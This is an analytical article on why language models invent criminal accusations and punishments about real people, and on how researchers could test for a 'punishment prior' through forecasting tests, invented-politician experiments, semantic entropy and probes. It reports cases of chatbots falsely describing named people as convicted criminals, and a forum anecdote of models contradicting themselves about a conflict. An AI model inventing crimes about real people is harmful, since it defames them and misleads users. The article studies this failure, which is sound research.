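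According to Landymore's *Google Pulls Down AI Chatbot After It Accuses Senator of Terrible Crime*, Google said that Gemma was a tool for developers and withdrew it from a public website. Google denied Blackburn's accusation that its models are biased against conservatives. Her example can't show whether they are, and in New York a different company's chatbot invented stories about members of both parties.

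*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, records a case in which ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison.

| | Offence | Person's role | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hood | Real | Invented | Invented: conviction and jail |
| Bernklau | Real, by other people | Invented | A confession, perhaps another man's |
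| New York lawmakers | Invented | Invented | Invented: mostly lost committee posts |
| Blackburn | Invented | Invented | None |
| Norwegian man | Invented | Invented | Invented: 21 years in prison |

A punishment prior should be most visible in the last column, where the pattern is mixed. Gemma's story ended with the accusation. The New York lawmakers who supposedly lost committee posts kept their seats, which counts as survival. City & State mentions one invented resignation among more than a dozen names. That rate is lower than in Basinger's data, where one-third of representatives involved in scandals failed to win another term. The comparison is rough because the lawmakers were in office at the time, and Meta AI's training text probably described them that way.

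### How a name could end up in the culprit's role

Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, explains the Copilot case by association. Bernklau's name appeared so often beside accounts of crimes, he writes in Nieman Lab, that words about crimes became the likeliest ones to go with it. That could explain why Copilot mentioned crimes, but it doesn't explain why Bernklau committed them in its account. A fuller explanation has three steps:

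1. The model connects a name with a scandal, because they appear together in its training text or in the question.
2. It has no firm memory of what the person did, so it gives them the role that people in such stories most often have, which is the accused.
3. It completes the story in the usual way, with charges, a conviction and a sentence.

Suppose that of every 100 people named in coverage of bribery cases, 90 are suspects and 10 are witnesses, whistleblowers or reporters. A model that always chooses the most common role labels all 100 as suspects. It is right about 90 of them, and its 10 errors are all false accusations, even if it doesn't overestimate how often bribers go to prison.

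Hood's invented jail term could have arisen this way. He says the real case ended in guilty pleas and heavy financial penalties, so some punishment would have been a reasonable guess for anyone in the role ChatGPT gave him. Whether 30 months was too harsh depends on what sentences the actual bribers received and what sentences ChatGPT would have reported for them. If it would have reported those correctly, its only error about Hood was his role.

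Two details from other cases suggest that a model may also supply a culprit because the story needs one. In one of the New York answers, Meta AI said the official had been criticized for failing to act on allegations against Chinedu Ochi, a state senator who doesn't exist. In 2023 ChatGPT summarized a real lawsuit for a journalist and falsely added that Mark Walters, a radio host who had no part in the case, was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025).

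### Evidence for the three steps

No published experiment seems to have tested the whole sequence, but several have tested something close to one of its steps.

A model can invent a story about someone only if it doesn't refuse to answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found internal signals that indicate whether a model recognizes a name. Changing these signals could make the model refuse questions about people it knew or invent facts about people it didn't. This may explain why Meta AI invented nothing about Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez or Senator Chuck Schumer. A state legislator's name may be familiar enough to prevent a refusal, while the model remembers too little about the person to give a true answer. But Gemma invented a story about Blackburn, even though she is also a national figure.

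Models also differ in how readily they refuse. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked several models about people and found that some often declined when they didn't recognize a name, while others always wrote a confident biography. The free version of ChatGPT made up no allegations when City & State gave it the same kind of prompt it had given Meta AI.

The best evidence for the second step is in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024). Zhang, Li and colleagues found that a common pattern in training text can override a rarer one, so that a model merges true statements into a false one. When asked who was *not* a physicist known for the theory of relativity, one model named Albert Einstein.

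In a controlled version, they trained models on made-up questions, many asking who was a renowned physicist and a few asking who was not. They measured how often a model answered a "not" question with the name that belonged to the ordinary question, then divided that by how often it gave the name correctly. For Llama-2-7B, the result was 73% when ordinary questions outnumbered "not" questions 10 to 1, and 83% at 100 to 1. A model could make the same error with reports that Hood was *not* charged, in coverage full of people who were. However, Zhang and colleagues tested small, older models, and none of their experiments involved roles in a crime.

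*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) shows why such errors can be so confident. The researchers invented 20,000 people and varied how strongly surnames predicted facts such as birth city. Even after models were trained to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, they said it less often when the surname strongly predicted the answer. The researchers also tested models including GPT-5 on real factual questions. When the subjects of the question and answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the models gave wrong answers with more confidence and repeated them more consistently. For decades, Bernklau's name appeared in the same articles as the crimes of the defendants he wrote about. Repeating a question is one way to detect confabulation, but in his case it might have produced the same accusation each time.

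Support for the third step is weaker. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, used a classifier to score how much an answer reads like a story, from 0 to 1. False answers scored higher than true ones in all three datasets. The largest gap was 0.62 to 0.52, but people, not models, had written the answers in that dataset. In the only dataset with false answers from ChatGPT, false answers scored 0.655 and true ones 0.638, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The score also doesn't show how a story ends, so a false account of an acquittal could score as high as one of a conviction.

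*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) explains the convincing detail more simply. Models guess about people who rarely appear in their training text, and they imitate real crime reports, even inventing articles and quotations from them. Gemma's false links fit this explanation. The punishment at the end of an invented crime story could be part of the same imitation.

Some false accusations can arise without any of these steps. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024) mentions a lawsuit over an answer that attributed a convicted terrorist's acts to a technology expert with the same name. The crime and conviction were real, but the model had confused two people. The Norwegian case could have a similar cause, though no published source seems to identify a namesake.

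### A stock culprit in the news

A forum post from 2026 claims that models also assign standard roles when they explain current events. Its writer questioned chatbots about Iran's missile strikes in response to an attack by the United States and Israel. In the writer's view, the models kept producing a story in which one culprit broke the rules and everyone else merely reacted. Over about ten turns, Grok both affirmed and denied that Iran had aimed only at military targets. Claude suggested that the American military buildup had helped Iran's government suppress protests, because people rally around their leaders when threatened. When the writer objected, Claude replied that it had applied this idea "as a generic template" without checking whether it fit.

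Commenters read the same conversations differently. One thought developers had trained the models to hedge about wars in the Middle East, just as they train them to be cautious about food safety, another of the writer's examples. The writer answered that such training should produce open hedging, but these models contradicted themselves and dropped conclusions they had just reached. Another commenter saw only a muddled answer in the Claude conversation and thought Claude's original point about the protests was partly right.

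The post is an anecdote about a few conversations and doesn't compare them with conflicts that lack an obvious culprit. The writer also relied on Claude to analyze its own behavior, but a model's explanation of an earlier answer is more generated text and may not describe how the model produced that answer. Even if the writer is right, the template covers who is to blame but not whether they are punished.

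### Why the cases don't give a rate

Several of the prompts suggested the offence. The New York prompts contained the words "sexual harassment", and the question about Blackburn named a crime. A model that makes up whatever it seems to be asked for might invent a charity award just as readily if given a lawmaker's name and the word "philanthropy". City & State doesn't report testing this. According to Wilding, in *Test case tanks*, the question about Hood seems to have concerned his role in the bribery scandal, so it mentioned the scandal but not his guilt. Bernklau's prompt is the strongest counterexample, because he entered only his name and town.

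The cases also come to light through complaints, and people mostly complain about falsehoods that hurt them. Suppose a model invents 1,000 stories about real people, half flattering and half damaging. If 1 in 50 damaging stories and 1 in 5,000 flattering ones lead to a complaint, the public will hear of about 10 damaging stories and probably no flattering ones. The model would then seem to invent only damaging stories, even though it has no bias toward them.

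This selection also affects which invented consequences become known. A made-up prison sentence is more shocking than a made-up accusation that led nowhere, and it's easier to disprove. A politician whom a model wrongly described as acquitted would have little reason to take legal action. No one appears to have counted invented acquittals, dismissals or successful comebacks, so we can't compare them with the invented punishments.

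The documented cases show that widely available chatbots have described innocent people as criminals, sometimes when nothing in the prompt suggested wrongdoing. They don't show how often this happens. Landymore reports at least six American defamation suits over AI-generated text by late 2025, but the number of suits depends on who can afford a lawyer, and Hood dropped his claim largely because of the cost. According to DW, 20% of answers about the news in the European broadcasters' study of AI assistants had major factual errors, but that figure includes errors of every kind.

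City & State's test comes closest to measuring how often chatbots invent such stories, because it started with a list of names and found invented stories about most of them. But it covered only Meta AI and one form of prompt, and the answers differed between the phone app and a desktop computer. The result could be far from typical even for Meta AI in 2024.

Repeating the famous questions today would reveal little, because companies have changed the answers for those names. OpenAI corrected Hood's role in a newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message, and Microsoft wrote a fixed reply about Bernklau. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* also reports that ChatGPT now searches current news articles for information, which should reduce inventions about people who have some coverage. But a search for a court reporter's name could return hundreds of articles with his byline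 above an account of someone else's crime, and the model would still have to work out whether he was the defendant.

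## How to test for a punishment prior

No published study appears to have tested language models for a punishment prior about politicians, but researchers have used most of the methods needed on other subjects. They could combine these methods to compare forecasts about real scandals with what happened, test how models respond to news about invented politicians, and check single answers.

### A forecasting test on real scandals

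The forecasting test needs scandals that broke after the model's knowledge cutoff. It pairs each politician in a scandal with one who isn't, from the same party, in the same kind of office and with a similarly safe seat. In separate conversations, the model estimates the chance that each politician will leave office by a set date and the chance that they will still be in office then.

Each of these parts has a precedent. Wang and colleagues used forecast dates after the models' training cutoffs, Spiro averaged signed errors, Cho and Koshiyama asked inverted pairs of questions, and Hamel and Miller matched members of Congress in scandals with similar colleagues. The two answers about each politician combine into one forecast:

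combined chance of leaving = (chance of leaving + 100 − chance of remaining) / 2

The forecasts in this table are invented, and the actual rates are Basinger's for the House:

| | Scandal | No scandal |
|---|---|---|
| "Will leave" | 48% | 20% |
| "Will remain" | 62% | 90% |
| Combined chance of leaving | 43% | 15% |
| Actually left | 33% | 12% |
| Average signed error, in points | +10 | +3 |

In both columns the two answers add up to 110%, so a yes-bias makes each answer 5 points too high. This bias cancels out in the combined forecast. The combined forecast still overestimates departures in both groups, but by 7 points more for politicians in scandals. This difference would support a punishment prior only if it also grew with the seriousness of the offense, as rated by people who don't know how each case ended.

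Hedging could hide a punishment prior in this comparison. A model that hedges by predicting halfway between the true rate and 50% would give 41.5% for the scandal group and 31% for the others. These predictions would be too high by 8.5 points for the scandal group and 19 points for the others, so the model would seem to underestimate the effect of scandals by about 10 points. If it also had a punishment prior of 10 points, it would seem to have almost no bias.

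Models may well overestimate the chance that a matched politician leaves within six months, because few do. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, tested 24 models on simulated worlds, including cities from an open version of the game SimCity. They paused each city, described it to the models, and replayed it 1,000 times from that point. The share of replays in which an event occurred served as its true probability. For rare events in these cities, the true probability averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%.

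Some of that gap comes from how Lee and colleagues selected the events. They picked events with a true probability of at most 5%, and any imprecise forecaster will overestimate, on average, events picked because they are unlikely. The matched politicians also have a low chance of leaving, so forecasts for them would be too high for the same reason. Researchers could solve this by adding a second comparison group of politicians without scandals who have about a one-in-three chance of leaving for other reasons, such as holding a marginal seat. Hedging would then affect this group and the politicians with scandals about equally.

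Researchers should also count refusals at each level of gravity. If a model declines to forecast the worst cases, its errors on the remaining ones could look unrelated to gravity.

### How outcomes leak into a test

The safest way to run the test is to ask the model about unresolved scandals and wait for the outcomes. For the legislator charged in December, that means waiting until June, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. Researchers therefore often use *backtesting*, in which a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. The risk is outcome leakage, where information from after that date reaches the model or shapes the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens.

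**Some questions can only have been settled one way by the time of the test.** Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher used the question to test a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so no one could yet have confirmed a "yes." A model that knows the question has been settled can infer that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found similar problems in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another.

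Scoring only settled questions is especially misleading for scandals, because a resignation settles a question immediately, while survival settles it only at the deadline. Suppose researchers ask whether each of 100 politicians will leave office within a year, and 20 have left after six months. If the researchers score only the questions settled by then, all 20 have the answer "yes". A model that gave 70% every time would have an average signed error of −30 points and seem to underestimate punishment. If 33 of the 100 leave by the end of the year, the model's true error is +37 points, which means it overestimated punishment. Researchers can avoid this problem by using only questions whose deadline has passed.

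Questions written from later news reports overrepresent events that happened. For example, a list of scandals compiled from articles about resignations would leave out most politicians who stayed in office. Researchers should start from the first report of each allegation, as Hamel and Miller did, and follow every case to the deadline.

**Events after the stated cutoff.** A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 usually answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model gave the meeting's date and place. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible meeting. Paleka and colleagues still advise testing only on events from at least a few months after the cutoff, or from after the model's release.

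Researchers often let a model search the web but restrict the results to pages dated before the forecast. These pages can still reveal what happened later. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 393 settled forecasting questions. For 41% of them, Google's date-filtered results included at least one page that directly revealed the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figure was 55%. Some sites had updated old pages, and some old articles had new headlines beside them. A 2024 profile of a governor could therefore appear next to a link about a successor's swearing-in.

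These leaks can make a model look far better than it is. On 93 questions from 2025, a model given pages with strong or direct leaks had a Brier score of 0.108, but with clean pages it scored 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. A test with leaks would also tend to miss a punishment prior, since a model that has read the outcome can answer without relying on its expectations.

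Asking the model to ignore what it knows does not work reliably. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that models asked to describe Twitter as of 2015 may mention Elon Musk's later purchase of it. The instruction "Use only information available before" a date worked better than "Assume today is" that date, and both worked better when placed before the question than after it. Special training cut leakage of later information by about 42 and 38 percentage points in two small models, but a researcher testing an existing chatbot can't retrain it.

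Wang and colleagues built a more careful system. Their models searched about 20 million news pages that a web crawler had saved before the forecast date, along with current web pages that another model had screened. The screening model was not given the question or the answer, so the outcome couldn't influence which pages it removed. It withheld 16% of the pages. In a check of 3,087 decisions, a more thorough review found that 14 of the pages it had allowed contained information from after the forecast date. Researchers could use the same method for scandals, provided the archive covers local news well enough.

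### How many scandals the test needs

Outcomes are either 0 or 1, so individual errors are large and a small average error is hard to detect. Suppose signed errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 and researchers want to detect a 10-point difference between politicians with and without scandals. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, which gives the factor 1.96, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one, which gives 0.84:

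questions per group = 2 × 0.4² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² ≈ 250

The standard deviation of 0.4 is realistic. A forecaster who gave every politician the right base rate from Basinger's House data would have standard deviations of 0.47 for the scandal group and 0.32 for the others. With those values, the calculation gives 256 questions per group.

Basinger found only 142 House scandals in two decades. With that many in each group, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 13 points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 1,000 scandals per group. Existing question sets don't help much. One version of ForecastBench had 6,402 questions, but only 335 were about politics and governance of any kind, according to a table Paleka and colleagues reprint from its developers. To have enough cases, a test that uses only scandals from the past few months would have to include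 state legislators, mayors and politicians in other countries.

Testing whether the error grows with the severity of the scandal is even harder. Researchers would need about 500 questions in each of four groups to detect a 10-point difference in error between grave and minor scandals. The groups are politicians with grave scandals, politicians with minor scandals, and a matched comparison group for each.

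Testing more models does not remove the need for more questions. If ten models forecast the same 250 scandals, they produce 2,500 forecasts but only 250 outcomes to check them against. Spiro's average correlation of 0.77 between models' errors partly reflects these shared outcomes. With that correlation, averaging ten models would reduce the number of questions needed from 250 to about 200, and adding more models could not reduce it below about 190. Testing several models is still useful for finding out whether they differ.

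The outcomes may also depend on one another. Paleka and colleagues point out that many political questions about 2025 depended on who won the 2024 presidential election. Candidates of the same party in the same state also face many of the same conditions. If a test included ten Texas Republicans with scandals, a bad year for their party could look like voters punishing each of them for a scandal. Spreading the cases over several elections and countries reduces this risk.

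### An evidence test with invented politicians

With invented politicians, researchers can change one detail at a time, and the model can't have memorized what happened to them. In the evidence test, researchers give a model a passage about an accused politician, followed by a news report that she either resigned or stayed in office. They then ask questions that depend on which of these happened and compare how often the model's answers agree with each kind of report.

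The two reports have to be equally surprising, which can mean equally likely given the base rate or equally likely according to the model. Suppose half of comparable politicians resign, but a model assigns resignation a 70% probability. The report comes from a newspaper that is ten times as likely to print either story if it is true as if it is false. A model that applies Bayes' rule correctly would then assign a probability of 96% to a reported resignation but only 81% to a reported survival. This gap comes entirely from the model's prior.

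If researchers instead choose cases in which the model itself gives each outcome a 50% chance, it should give either report a 91% chance of being true. A remaining gap would mean that something besides the model's forecast lowers its confidence in reports of survival. Researchers should run both versions, because a model with a strong punishment prior could still rate both reports as equally likely to be true in the second.

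The articles also need to match in form. Augenstein reports that models make more use of documents that resemble the question and are less faithful to long ones. An article about a resignation shares more words with the question "Did she resign?" than an article about her staying in office does, so researchers should also ask "Is she still in office?" They should keep the articles the same length. The articles should also be realistic, since models reject artificial ones more often.

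Tests with invented politicians don't cover cases where a report conflicts with what the model learned in training. To cover them, researchers could implant the accusations through training, as Slocum and colleagues did with other false facts, and then give the model reports of a conviction or acquittal. This would be much more expensive and would require a model they can train.

**Changing one detail.** *CogBias* measured other biases by giving models each case twice, with and without the detail that might cause the bias, and comparing the answers. For scandals, researchers could change these details:

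- *Gravity:* The legislator takes a large bribe or uses office stamps for campaign mail, with equally strong evidence and equally loyal party leaders.
- *Party:* A change in the forecast when only the party label changes points to partisan bias, unless the seat's voters would also treat the two parties differently.
- *Office:* Removal rates differ between offices, so a model that gives a senator and a representative the same forecast may be hedging.
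- *Number of articles:* The model reads one copy of a news agency's story or ten. Ten independent investigations would be new evidence, but ten copies are not.

If researchers change the gravity of the offense, a higher forecast for bribery could be right. A simulation like those of Lee and colleagues would provide a correct answer to compare with the forecast. Researchers could program a legislature in which the chance of removal depends on the evidence, the party leaders and the safety of the seat, but not on the offense. They would give the model records of several hundred earlier scandals in that legislature, so that it could learn what removal depends on, and then ask it about a new one.

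Researchers would also need fewer cases, because they could compare each forecast with a known probability instead of a single outcome. If the forecast errors had a standard deviation of 0.15, about 35 cases per group would be enough to detect a 10-point difference. But a model that does well in an artificial legislature could still overestimate punishment in a real one, where it wouldn't be given several hundred records.

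The table shows made-up forecasts of the chance of removal that would support each explanation. The correct forecast is 30% in every case, and the last three columns all concern the grave offense.

| Explanation | Minor offense | Grave offense | Ten copies of the article | Calculated from "will remain" | Asked separately whether she *should* go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment prior | 32% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
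| Yes-bias | 35% | 35% | 35% | 25% | 35% |
| Coverage effect | 30% | 30% | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Outdated base rate | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Confusing "should" with "will" | 32% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |

Real results would probably mix several of these patterns. Acceptance rates distinguish fewer explanations than the forecasts do, because anything that raises a model's forecast of removal, including an outdated base rate, will also make the model less likely to accept a report that the politician stayed in office.

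One study's results suggest that researchers should measure how far a forecast moves as well as its direction. In a strategy game with competing civilizations, Lee and colleagues told models one true fact about the future and asked for a new forecast. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than 5 points, the forecasts moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. The models ran at low reasoning settings, so these figures may understate what the models can do.

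### Checking a single answer

Tests on hundreds of cases can show how a model tends to err, but a reader usually has only one answer to check. Suppose a chatbot writes that an indicted state treasurer "pleaded guilty in October, resigned and is serving 30 months." Each claim needs its own source. Court records can show whether the treasurer pleaded guilty, an official list of officeholders can confirm the resignation, and prison records can confirm the sentence. The reader also has to check that the records are about the same person.

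Comparing answers with and without documents helps locate the error. If the guilty plea appears only when the model has articles to read, the model may have misread one, perhaps by attributing the donor's plea to the treasurer. If the plea appears only without them, it came from memory or was made up, and the articles corrected it. If it appears both times and no article mentions a plea, the model is adding it to what it read.

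**Semantic entropy** measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when someone repeats a question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it to catch confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change for arbitrary reasons. It works in three steps:

1. Ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks its words.
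2. Group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "The judge dismissed the case" and "The judge threw out the case" form one group.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all the answers agree and rises as they spread out.

Suppose ten answers to "What happened in the treasurer's case?" include five convictions, three dismissals and two pending trials. A simple version of the method uses the share of answers in each group:

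entropy = −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 1.49 bits

The maximum for ten answers is 3.32 bits, when all ten differ. A value of 1.49 is a reason not to trust the answer, but it doesn't show which group is right, and here the true answer, dismissal, is in the minority.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Given a random wrong answer and a random right one, the method rates the wrong one as more uncertain about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that ignores meaning. They also applied it to 150 claims in short biographies written by GPT-4. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered them several times.

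That procedure could miss an invented punishment. A model might turn the claim that the treasurer is serving 30 months into the question "How long is her sentence?" The answers could range from 18 months to five years and still all imply that she is in prison. "What happened in her case?" is a better question because it doesn't imply that she is guilty.

More fundamentally, semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats consistently. If all ten answers falsely state that a jury convicted the treasurer, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten were correct. Farquhar and colleagues say that they did not design the method for such errors. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that about 12% of a small Llama model's false answers were identical across all ten attempts. Training models to vary their wording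 usually made errors easier to detect, but it requires access to the model.

Later details in an invented story may also be harder to catch than the first. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy in long answers from four small Qwen models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim. So once a model has written that the treasurer pleaded guilty, it may add a prison term with little sign of uncertainty.

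A punishment prior is a consistent tendency, so low entropy in a model's answers is not evidence against one. Grouping the answers by outcome is more informative. Researchers could ask a model how the cases of invented defendants ended, then count how many answers describe convictions and how many describe acquittals or dismissals. This count would include the favorable fabrications that nobody complains about. Researchers would also need a base rate, because most real defendants are convicted in some court systems.

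**Probes** are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect signs of error, for example by telling true answers from false ones. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that Kossen and colleagues developed in 2024 to estimate semantic entropy with less compute than repeating every question requires.

Probes have trouble detecting the errors that matter most here, which are false answers that depend strongly on what a model associates with a name. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two often appear together. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared these errors with false answers that did not depend strongly on such associations, such as a guess about the birthplace of someone the model knew nothing about. In a Llama model,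 detection methods scored 0.48 to 0.69 on the association errors and 0.86 to 0.93 on the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The model's internal activity seems to reflect whether it is recalling an association more than whether its answer is true. If so, probes might detect an invented conviction for an unknown state legislator but miss one for the court reporter Martin Bernklau, because his name appeared beside reports of real crimes for decades.

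A probe for the punishment prior would be hard to interpret. *CogBias* trained probes to distinguish prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut from prompts that warned against it, with 97.8% accuracy. But the probes may have detected the instruction rather than a biased judgment. A probe trained on grave and minor scandals could similarly learn to recognize bribery, which a model needs to do whether or not it predicts punishment.

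### What written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning before they give a forecast, but this reasoning may not show what caused an error. A model might write that "public outrage will force her out" and forecast 70%, then give the same forecast for a different reason on the next attempt.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) studied such differences in forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 other events. The researchers defined a *crux* as a question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They asked a model to name the cruxes in advance, then compared its list with the disagreements in many completed forecasts. The two lists overlapped less than if the researchers had randomly shuffled the same cruxes between them.

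A single completed forecast was more useful but still missed many cruxes. For the basketball games, five forecasts contained on average 61% of the distinct cruxes found in nine, and the number of distinct cruxes was still rising at the ninth forecast. Small models wrote these forecasts, so stronger ones may better anticipate their own reasoning.

Comparing many forecasts, like measuring semantic entropy, misses assumptions that all the forecasts share. If every forecast is based on the assumption that bribery ends careers, that assumption isn't a crux, because the forecasts don't differ on it. Researchers would find disagreements about the trial date or the party leaders' opinion, while the shared assumption raised every forecast. They can test for that assumption more directly by changing the offense and checking whether the forecast changes, regardless of the written reasoning.

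### Remedies and their costs

Researchers have tested remedies, but none on political scandals. The simplest is to ask the model to consider base rates. Schoenegger and colleagues found that asking first for the historical frequency of similar events lowered the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.8%, and a prompt about frequencies lowered it to 42.7%. Neither improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. A model that overestimates how often scandals end careers may also give too high a base rate when asked for one.

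Forecasts made with the prompt that recommended Bayesian reasoning were an average of 19.9 points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 for a plain question. They were also less accurate, so the added confidence was unjustified. Schoenegger and colleagues then tried combinations of prompts, including on two early reasoning models, and found none that reliably helped.

Users who put the base rate in the prompt don't have to rely on the model's own estimate of it. In Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios, models repeated a stated probability correctly. But it can be hard to find a rate that fits the question. Basinger's 33% covers the period up to the next election, so supplying it for a six-month forecast could cause the overestimate the user wanted to prevent. For many offices, nobody has published a suitable figure.

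Warning a model about a bias can make the bias worse. In *CogBias*, such warnings greatly reduced the tendency to choose whichever option came first, but they lowered accuracy by 4.4% on judgment problems, which include tests of base-rate neglect. An instruction not to assume that wrongdoing will be punished could also push a model too far toward predicting survival. Researchers would have to test the instruction both on scandals that politicians survived and on scandals that they didn't.

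*CogBias* also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it answers. This reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. Llama kept almost all of its other abilities, but steering Qwen away from biases of judgment lowered its scores on other tests by up to 19 percentage points. The method requires access to the model's internals, so users of ChatGPT or Claude can't apply it.

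Training a model to decline to answer is more promising for some invented stories than for others. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions it had answered wrongly and answer those it had got right. It learned to refuse 82% of the questions where its error didn't depend on an association with the name, but only 33% of those where it did.

Models generally forecast better when they did more research before answering. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the models that read the most pages per question tended to gain the most accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained less than average. Reading more takes time and money, and for a scandal the extra pages may be many more articles about the charges. Techniques for making models use such documents properly have had mixed results, and Augenstein reports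 that none is clearly best.
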